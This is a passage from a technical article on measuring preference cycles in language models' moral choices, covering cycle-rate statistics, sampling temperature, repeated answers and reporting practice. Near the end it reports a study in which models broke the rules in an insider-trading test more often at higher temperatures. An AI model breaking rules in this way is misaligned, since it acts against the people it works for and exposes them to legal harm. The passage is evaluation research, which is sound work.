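For each of the four groups of people, the researchers first chose 30 cases and compared all 435 pairs. They then compared a random 40 per cent of the pairs in the full group. Only 6.4 per cent of triads have all three comparisons under this sampling, but that is still about 363,000 complete triads among the single adults.

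The estimates of ζ for the full groups ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, which correspond to cycle rates of about 5.2 per cent for Qwen on families and 1.8 per cent for Llama on single adults. Llama's cycle rate on single adults was slightly lower than the 1.9 per cent in Wasson and colleagues' 60 moral sets, even though its ζ was also lower, at 0.929 compared with their average of 0.954. The difference in ζ comes entirely from the number of items.

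Some of the measured cycles may come from how the researchers recorded answers. Both prompts allowed the model to answer "Tie", but the formulas for T and ζ don't account for ties. Some replies stated one decision and then argued for the other. The researchers used Qwen 2.5 7B to extract a final decision from each reply, so an error by Qwen could reverse an arrow.

### Why the cycle rate looked constant

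Pokharel and colleagues report that r stayed roughly constant as the number of items grew. They conclude that language models' errors don't have the structure of a Bradley–Terry model, in which r falls as 1/n².

But their method would have found a constant rate whatever the models answered. To get sets of different sizes, they took random subsets of each group, containing between 10 and 77.5 per cent of its members, and reused the answers they already had. Every triad in the group has the same chance of being in a random subset of a given size, so the average cycle rate in the subsets must match the rate in the whole group, apart from sampling error. The seven acts at the start of this section showed the same effect.

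The cycle rate would stay flat across random subsets of different sizes even if the answers came from an equally spaced Bradley–Terry model. A random tenth of the items would be spread over the whole scale, with gaps about ten times as wide on average. The 1/n² rule applies to a set that grows while the gaps stay the same, but in random subsets the gaps shrink as the set grows.

The researchers also argue that an equally spaced model with a fixed gap would give a ζ very close to 1 for hundreds of items, but they did not find this. Their result is reasonable evidence against equal spacing with a sizeable gap, but not against Bradley–Terry models in general. If the households' scores were spread evenly over a range of about 8 units, the expected cycle rate would be 5.2 per cent, and over 15 units, 1.8 per cent. These match the highest and lowest rates in the study.

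Random subsets are still useful for a pilot study. A researcher can estimate the cycle rate among 500 vignettes by testing the model on every pair in a random 30 of them, and the estimate will be right on average. But it doesn't show how the rate would change with 500 vignettes of a different kind. To find that out, a researcher could measure the rate in sets with the same number of items but different ranges of severity, and then in sets with the same range but different numbers of items.

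### Consistency within a run and agreement between runs

Pokharel and colleagues also asked whether a model with a high ζ produces the same ranking each time. They ran the full procedure twice for each model, with a new random 40 per cent of pairs in each run, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

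The table shows how far Llama led on ζ and Qwen on τ. Each cell gives ζ first and then τ:

| Group | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.867, 0.880 | 0.815, 0.885 | 0.793, 0.930 |
| Young people | 0.917, 0.923 | 0.851, 0.887 | 0.839, 0.925 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900, 0.895 | 0.839, 0.896 | 0.819, 0.897 |

The same two models led among the single adults. A possible explanation is that Qwen's answers contain loops but are stable, so the same loops appear in both runs and lead to the same ranking.

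The evidence that Qwen is more stable than Llama is strongest for families, where Qwen's τ is 0.05 higher. For young people and emergency patients, the gap is only about 0.002. Each τ comes from a single pair of runs, so another pair could easily reverse the order. These results don't establish that Qwen is always more stable.

The number of items, n, also affects agreement between runs, but differently from how it affects ζ. In a larger set, each item takes part in more comparisons, so random errors affect its final position less. In Pokharel and colleagues' simulated complete sets with a ζ of 0.5, τ was about 0.55 for 20 items and 0.79 for 100. At the same ζ, the larger sets had noisier individual comparisons but still gave more stable rankings.

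The share of pairs compared also affects τ. In simulations with 30 items and a ζ of 0.86, τ rose from about 0.55 with a fifth of the pairs to exactly 1 with all of them. Part of this rise is automatic, because both rankings used subsets of the same answers, and those subsets were identical when all the pairs were included. The researchers suggest that an evaluator who sees a high ζ and a low τ may need more comparisons, but fresh answers would be a better test.

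### What to report

Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting the share of inputs with at least one violation and the distribution of violation rates across inputs, as well as the average. This is good advice within a study, where every set has the same size. To allow comparisons between studies, researchers should also report:

- The number of items in each set, the number of complete triads, and how many of them are circular. A reader can calculate r and ζ for any set size from these.
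- How they chose the items, including how far apart the items are in severity. Human ratings are a rough guide for moral vignettes. The distribution of the model's choice probabilities is more direct, because it shows how many of the comparisons were close.
- Results for random subsets of a common size. Someone with fifty vignettes who wants to compare them with Wasson and colleagues' sets can draw many groups of seven and report the share with a cycle and the average number of reversals. This only works downwards, because seven-item results don't determine what a fifty-item set would contain.
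- A margin of error that treats the items, not the triads, as the sample. Fifty items contain 19,600 triads, but these share the same fifty items. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya show that when some items are involved in more loops than others, the error in r shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes about 200 items. They also provide a method for calculating confidence intervals for ζ from a single complete set.

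## How repeats and sampling temperature change the cycle rate

A researcher also chooses how many times to ask each question and what sampling temperature to use. Asking more times doesn't change the choice probabilities, but it changes which cycles appear among the majority answers. Temperature does change the probabilities, but for the simplest kind of answer it keeps the acts in the same order.

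### One answer per pair

With one independent answer per pair, the chance of a loop is the sum of the chances of its two directions, as in the earlier examples:

P(loop) = p(A,B) × p(B,C) × p(C,A) + [1 − p(A,B)] × [1 − p(B,C)] × [1 − p(C,A)]

With triples written as (p(A,B), p(B,C), p(A,C)), the triple (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) follows the order A, B, C and has a loop rate of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.22. The earlier probabilistic cycle, (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), has a loop rate of 0.28.

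The formula is easier to interpret if each probability is replaced by its distance from one half. Let x = p(A,B) − ½, y = p(B,C) − ½ and z = p(C,A) − ½. Then

P(loop) = ¼ + xy + yz + zx

In a probabilistic cycle, the three distances have the same sign, so the product of any two is positive and the cycle rate is above 25 per cent, the rate that coin flips would give. A triad with a rate below 25 per cent therefore can't contain a probabilistic cycle.

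However, a rate above 25 per cent doesn't prove that there is one. The triple (1, 1, 0.51) satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, yet 49 per cent of its rounds are loops, because the first two answers are certain and the third is nearly a coin flip. Triples that satisfy the moderate condition never exceed 25 per cent. In these triples, z is negative and its magnitude is at least the smaller of x and y, so the negative products xz and yz outweigh the positive product xy.

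### Majorities of several answers

Majority voting widens the gap between the two triples' cycle rates. With 11 answers per pair, an option with probability 0.6 wins the majority 75 per cent of the time, and one with probability 0.7 wins it 92 per cent. Putting these figures into the loop formula gives a cycle rate of 10 per cent for the transitive triple and 44 per cent for the cyclic one.

| Answers per pair | Loops, (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) | Loops, (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) |
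|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 28% |
| 3 | 19% | 32% |
| 5 | 16% | 35% |
| 11 | 10% | 44% |
| 21 | 5% | 57% |
| 51 | 0.7% | 80% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 94% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% |

Repeating each comparison lowers the measured cycle rate when the model ranks the options consistently and raises it when the model's preferences are cyclic. Two researchers studying the same cyclic model could therefore report rates of 28 and 94 per cent and both be right about what they measured.

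To estimate the single-answer rate, a researcher can put the shares of answers into the loop formula without taking majorities. Eleven answers to each of three pairs can be combined into 11³ = 1,331 hypothetical rounds, and the formula gives the share of those rounds that are loops. If the answers are independent, the expected result for the transitive triple is 22 per cent however many answers the researcher collects per pair, though more repeats make the estimate more precise.

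### Close pairs and ties

The closer a model is to choosing evenly between two acts, the more repeats it takes to find the likelier answer. For the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time, a pair needs 15 answers if the likelier answer has a probability of 0.7, about 65 at 0.6, about 270 at 0.55 and about 6,800 at 0.51. Near 0.5, halving the distance from 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. A set of seven acts needs more answers per pair, because the majority must be right for all 21 pairs. If every pair is at 0.6, about 190 answers per pair give a 95 per cent chance that all 21 are correct.

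Repeating the question does not settle a pair that is exactly even, however many times it is asked. If two of the three pairs are even, two of the distances in the formula are zero, so the loop rate is 25 per cent for any odd number of answers.

Asking about each pair an odd number of times avoids ties. If a model picks one option with probability 0.6, ten answers split five to five 20 per cent of the time. If the researcher breaks ties with a coin flip, a majority of ten is exactly as accurate as a majority of nine, so the tenth answer adds no accuracy. Showing each pair equally often in both presentation orders always gives an even total. It is better to collect an odd number of answers in each order and take the two majorities separately, which also shows whether position changed the winner.

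Many moral choices need few repeats because a model gives the same answer each time. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) ran four models 100 times on each of 144 versions of three moral dilemmas, at a temperature of 0.7. In 52 per cent of model-version pairs, all 100 answers were the same. This share was 64 per cent for GPT-4o and 33 per cent for Mistral Large. It was 70 per cent for choices between many and few people, and 40 per cent for choices between young and old people.

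The models' answers were even more lopsided in the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues. At a temperature of 1, the less common answer made up 0.24 per cent of responses for Llama 3.3 70B and 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with 17.3 per cent among the human participants. When a model gives the same answer nearly every time, asking 60 times reveals little more than asking five times. It is sensible to ask about every pair a few times and then collect a large, fixed number of new answers for the close ones. Stopping as soon as one option leads would make the model's preferences on close pairs look stronger than they are.

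### Temperature and one-token answers

Suppose the model's whole answer is the token "1" or "2". Before drawing a token, the model gives each one a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is the temperature. The odds of "1" over "2" are therefore

e^(z₁/T) ÷ e^(z₂/T) = e^((z₁ − z₂)/T)

Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by T, giving (z₁ − z₂)/T. Other tokens don't affect the odds, although at high temperatures the model gives more replies that are neither "1" nor "2".

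Halving the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds of choosing one option over the other, and doubling it to 2 takes their square root. For example, an option chosen with probability 0.6 at T = 1 has odds of 1.5. At T = 0.5 the odds are 2.25 and the probability is 0.69. At T = 2 the odds are 1.22 and the probability is 0.55.

Dividing the log-odds by a positive temperature T changes neither their signs nor their order, so every probability stays on the same side of one half and the ranking of the probabilities stays the same. Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity only compare probabilities with one half and with each other, so each condition holds either at every temperature above zero or at none. Probabilities that fit a Bradley–Terry model also still fit one, with all its scores divided by T.

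This means that some published results apply beyond the temperature at which they were measured. Wasson and colleagues set the temperature to 1 so that they could read the model's unscaled probabilities. Their 39 circular triads and the 36 choice sets that passed the weak condition would be the same at any other temperature above zero, because they tested each prompt and presentation order separately.

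The single-answer loop rate does change:

| Temperature | Loops, (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) | Loops, (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 36% |
| 1 | 22% | 28% |
| 2 | 24% | 26% |
| Very high | 25% | 25% |

The triples in the column headings are the probabilities at T = 1. Lowering the temperature has much the same effect as taking the majority of repeated answers. For these two triples, a single answer at T = 0.5 gives almost the same loop rates as a majority of five at T = 1.

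When the choices have an order, the cycle rate doesn't always rise with temperature. The triple (0.99, 0.99, 0.55) produces cycles in 44 per cent of rounds at T = 1, but 40 per cent at T = 2 and 12 per cent at T = 0.1. At T = 1 the first two choices are nearly certain and the third is close to even. The rate falls at T = 2 because raising the temperature makes the first two choices less certain, and it falls at T = 0.1 because lowering the temperature enough makes the third more certain.

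The log-odds rule also converts probabilities between temperatures. If a model gives the same answer 100 times at T = 0.7, the other answer probably has less than a 3 per cent chance of being sampled at that temperature. For a one-token answer, that limit corresponds to about 8 per cent at T = 1. Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence of a settled judgement at a low temperature than at a high one.

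### Measures that depend on temperature

Eight of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets met the stricter threshold of 0.9 on every choice. To reach 0.9 at T = 0.5, a choice must have a probability of at least 0.75 at T = 1. To reach it at T = 2, the probability at T = 1 must be at least 0.988. At a low enough temperature, all 36 sets with a consistent order would pass, apart from any with exact ties. The threshold therefore measures how decisive a model is at one temperature, and a 0.9 threshold can be interpreted only if that temperature is reported.

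Temperature also changes the size of a strong-transitivity deficit. For the triple (0.9, 0.6, 0.7), the deficit is 0.20 at T = 1, about 0.14 at T = 0.5 and 0.15 at T = 2, and it almost vanishes as T approaches zero. For the cycle (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), it grows from 0.20 at T = 1 to 0.38 at T = 0.5. Chawla and colleagues sampled each model at the default temperature in its configuration, which may differ between models. Some of the gap between GPT-OSS's excess of 0.026 and OLMo's 0.092 could come from differences in those defaults.

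Changing the temperature can change the result of the mixture test in either direction. The triple (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) passes at T = 1, because a mixture of orders can produce it. At T = 0.5 it becomes (9/13, 9/13, 4/13), or about (0.69, 0.69, 0.31), and fails because the left side of the triangle inequality is 9/13 + 9/13 − 4/13 = 14/13, which is over the limit of 1. Si's triple (0.9, 0.9, 0.6) fails at T = 1 but passes at T = 2, where it becomes (0.75, 0.75, 0.55).

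At a high enough sampling temperature, any choice set passes the mixture test if none of its probabilities is exactly 0 or 1, because all the probabilities approach one half. Wasson and colleagues found that 13 of 60 sets fitted a mixture, but that count applies only at T = 1. This dependence on temperature is a problem for using the test to measure moral pluralism, since a developer could raise the score by raising the temperature.

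### Repeats at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token. For a one-token answer, a single reply at this setting therefore gives the same arrow as the majority of unlimited repeats at any higher temperature. When the provider withholds token probabilities, this method draws a tournament with the fewest queries.

Repeating the question at temperature zero adds no information because the model gives the same answer each time. A choice with a probability of 0.51 at T = 1 looks the same as one with 0.99. If a researcher treated twenty identical answers as independent and used them to estimate how settled the choice is at T = 1, the confidence interval would be far too narrow.

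Repeated answers at temperature zero aren't always identical. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often language models used as judges changed their verdicts on repeated trials. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, and on one of them the flip rate was 50 per cent. The likely causes are rounding differences and the way a provider batches requests. Such changes should be most common where the top two answers are almost tied, but their frequency is not an estimate of the model's choice probability.

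### When temperature changes the majority

Changing the temperature can flip the majority choice unless each choice probability comes from one prompt and one token. Suppose a researcher averages the probability of choosing A over three prompts, and the log-odds of A over B at T = 1 are 3, −1 and −1. The probabilities are then 0.953, 0.269 and 0.269, which average 0.497, so B wins. At T = 2 they are 0.818, 0.378 and 0.378, which average 0.524, so A wins.

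At low temperatures each prompt counts almost as one vote, so the average favours B, which is preferred in two of the three prompts. At high temperatures the average follows the mean log-odds, which favours A because the first prompt favours A strongly enough to outweigh the other two.

A reversal like this can create a cycle. In the next example, the first prompt gives the order C, A, B and the other two give B, C, A:

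| Choice | Log-odds under the three prompts | Average at T = 1 | Average at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3, −1, −1 | 0.497 | 0.524 |
| B over C | −1, 1, 1 | 0.577 | 0.541 |
| C over A | 1, 1, 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 |

The averages follow the order B, C, A at a temperature of 1 but form a cycle at 2. No single prompt produces a cycle at any temperature.

Averaging only two conditions, such as the two presentation orders, can't reverse a majority in this way. The average of two probabilities is above one half exactly when the sum of their log-odds is positive, and dividing both by T doesn't change the sign of the sum. But the ranking of the averages can still change. At T = 1, a pair with log-odds of 4 in one order and 0 in the other averages 0.74, below the 0.82 of a pair with 1.5 in both orders. At T = 2, the first pair averages 0.69 and the second 0.68. So with two orders averaged,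 temperature can't change whether the weak condition holds, but it can change whether the moderate or strong one does.

Wasson and colleagues' aggregate rankings average 12 conditions and Chawla and colleagues' main dataset pools eight, so neither has even that protection.

### Reasoning and truncated sampling

When a model reasons before answering, its probability of choosing each option is an average over all the reasoning it might write. Temperature affects both how likely the model is to write a given piece of reasoning and how likely it is to choose each option afterwards.

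Suppose the first word of the reasoning determines the verdict. One first word has a probability of 0.4 and leads to A, while two others have a probability of 0.3 each and lead to B. At T = 1, the model picks B 60 per cent of the time. At T = 0.25, it picks A 61 per cent of the time. At temperature zero, it always picks A, the less common answer at T = 1, because the most likely first word leads there. For a reasoning model, a tournament drawn at temperature zero can therefore have different arrows and different cycles from one drawn from sampled majorities.

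*Principled Under Pressure* checks whether a model's answers are stable across repeats and temperatures. The models reasoned in free text about what a person in a moral scenario should do, once at temperature zero and eight times at 0.7. When the temperature-zero answer disagreed with the majority of the eight, the researchers marked the scenario as unstable, excluded it and reported how many they had excluded. Excluding unstable scenarios is reasonable when each one stands alone. In a study of cycles, it would remove close pairs and leave some triads incomplete, probably the ones most likely to form cycles.

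Truncated sampling also changes the probabilities. In top-p sampling with a limit of 0.9, the model draws only from the most likely tokens, taken in order until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If the answer is a single token, an option with probability 0.92 becomes certain, while one with probability 0.88 is unchanged. Truncation can't reverse the majority in such answers, but it can hide a violation of the strong condition. The triple (0.97, 0.92, 0.93) violates that condition, but truncation turns all three probabilities into 1, which satisfies it. Truncation can also stop a mixture from fitting. The triple (0.92, 0.85, 0.8) satisfies the triangle inequality, but truncation changes it to (1, 0.85, 0.8), which doesn't. When the model reasons before answering, truncation can change the majority because it removes unlikely steps in the reasoning.

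### Moral decisiveness at a fixed temperature

Running every model at T = 1 doesn't make them equally random. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten models twenty moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials at a temperature of 1. Each dilemma had two courses of action. The models rated how acceptable each course was, and the difference between the average ratings gave a stance θ between −1 and 1. Huang then fitted a curve that predicts the models' answers to yes-or-no questions about the same dilemmas. Leaving out a term for the effect of the question's form, the curve is

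P(choosing the first course) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ/s))

The parameter s measures how mixed a model's answers stay when the ratings differ slightly. If s is small, even a slight difference produces a nearly certain answer. Fitted values ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. With a stance of 0.1, a model would choose the first course 97 per cent of the time if its s were 0.03, and 53 per cent of the time if its s were 0.95.

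The effect on loops could be very large. Suppose three acts were spaced 0.1 apart on such a scale and pairwise choices followed the same curve. The single-answer loop rate would be 0.2 per cent with s = 0.03 and almost 25 per cent with s = 0.95, even though both models rank the acts in the same order and have the same temperature.

Temperature and s have the same effect on the probabilities of a one-token answer. At temperature T, the log-odds are θ/(sT), so halving s is equivalent to halving T. To separate the two, Huang took two open-weight models and compared their token probabilities with how often they gave each answer. The effective sampling temperatures were 1.00 for Nemotron 3 Nano and 0.90 for Qwen 3.6 35B, close to the set temperature of 1. Their values of s were only 0.30 and 0.27, and switching on reasoning reduced these to 0.13 and 0.15.

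This is fairly good evidence that s reflects how a model turns its ratings into verdicts and not just the sampler, although it comes from only two models. Comparing s across models is harder because a model that uses a narrow part of the rating scale will have a smaller s than one that spreads out its ratings, even if their verdicts are identical. Huang also cautions that the scale may not have the same units in every model.

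Huang also resent some identical prompts days or weeks later. The two answers agreed 98.8 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, all at T = 1. Agreement between repeats gives a quick estimate of how many cycles randomness would produce. If a model follows one preference order with the same probability p on every pair, two answers to the same question disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and a triad forms a cycle half as often, with probability p(1 − p). Luna's disagreement rate of 14.4 per cent would imply a cycle rate of about 7 per cent, and Sonnet's rate of 1.2 per cent would imply 0.6 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because the prompts were yes-or-no questions and labelled choices about dilemmas. Still, a cycle rate far above half the disagreement rate would suggest that something besides randomness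 around one order contributes to the cycles.

### Experiments that vary temperature or repeats

No published study seems to have varied the temperature and counted cycles among moral choices. Dickerson and colleagues compare how often each type of patient wins at temperatures of 0, 1 and 2, but win rates don't show whether the choices form cycles.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that temperature can reverse a moral choice. It reports how often models broke the rules in an insider-trading test at different temperatures. DeepSeek V3.1 broke them in 5.3 per cent of runs at temperature zero and 53.3 per cent at 0.6, but less often at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7 per cent to about 30 per cent at 0.7 and above. Rates varied by only 3 to 10 percentage points between batches of 300 runs at the same temperature, so sampling error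 can't explain DeepSeek's 48-point rise.

DeepSeek's result could not occur in a one-token choice between two options, because raising the temperature moves the less likely answer's probability towards one half but never past it. It can occur when the model writes a longer response, because each word affects the next. The test concerned a single act rather than a choice between two wrongs, but if pairwise moral choices made after reasoning behave the same way, some arrows will change direction with temperature, and cycles will appear or vanish as a result.

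Rankings of less serious preferences look much more stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B choose between 15 countries on six traits and repeated the experiment at five temperatures from 0 to 0.8. The rankings had a correlation of at least 0.976 with those at T = 1, and countries moved by about half a place or less on average. The cycle rate could still have changed, because a country's rank depends on its record against all the others, and the rate of cycles among single answers can change a great deal while the order stays the same.

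*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, found no significant difference in overall score between temperature zero and the vendors' recommended settings for any of eleven models. A model's overall score can stay the same even when its individual choices change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Evidence on repeats comes mainly from *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested whether models refuse harmful requests. One answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the result from five answers 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. Using three answers raised agreement at temperature 1 to 94.8 per cent. These figures are somewhat too high because the answers being checked were also among the five. Even so, an error rate of one in ten would reverse about two of the 21 pairwise choices in a seven-act set.

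The missing experiment on moral cycles needs no new queries for one-token answers. Researchers could use the probabilities Wasson and colleagues released to calculate the single-answer cycle rate at every temperature and for any number of repeats. For reasoning models, they would have to sample the same moral pairs again at several temperatures, with enough repeats at each to distinguish a reversed majority from a narrow one.
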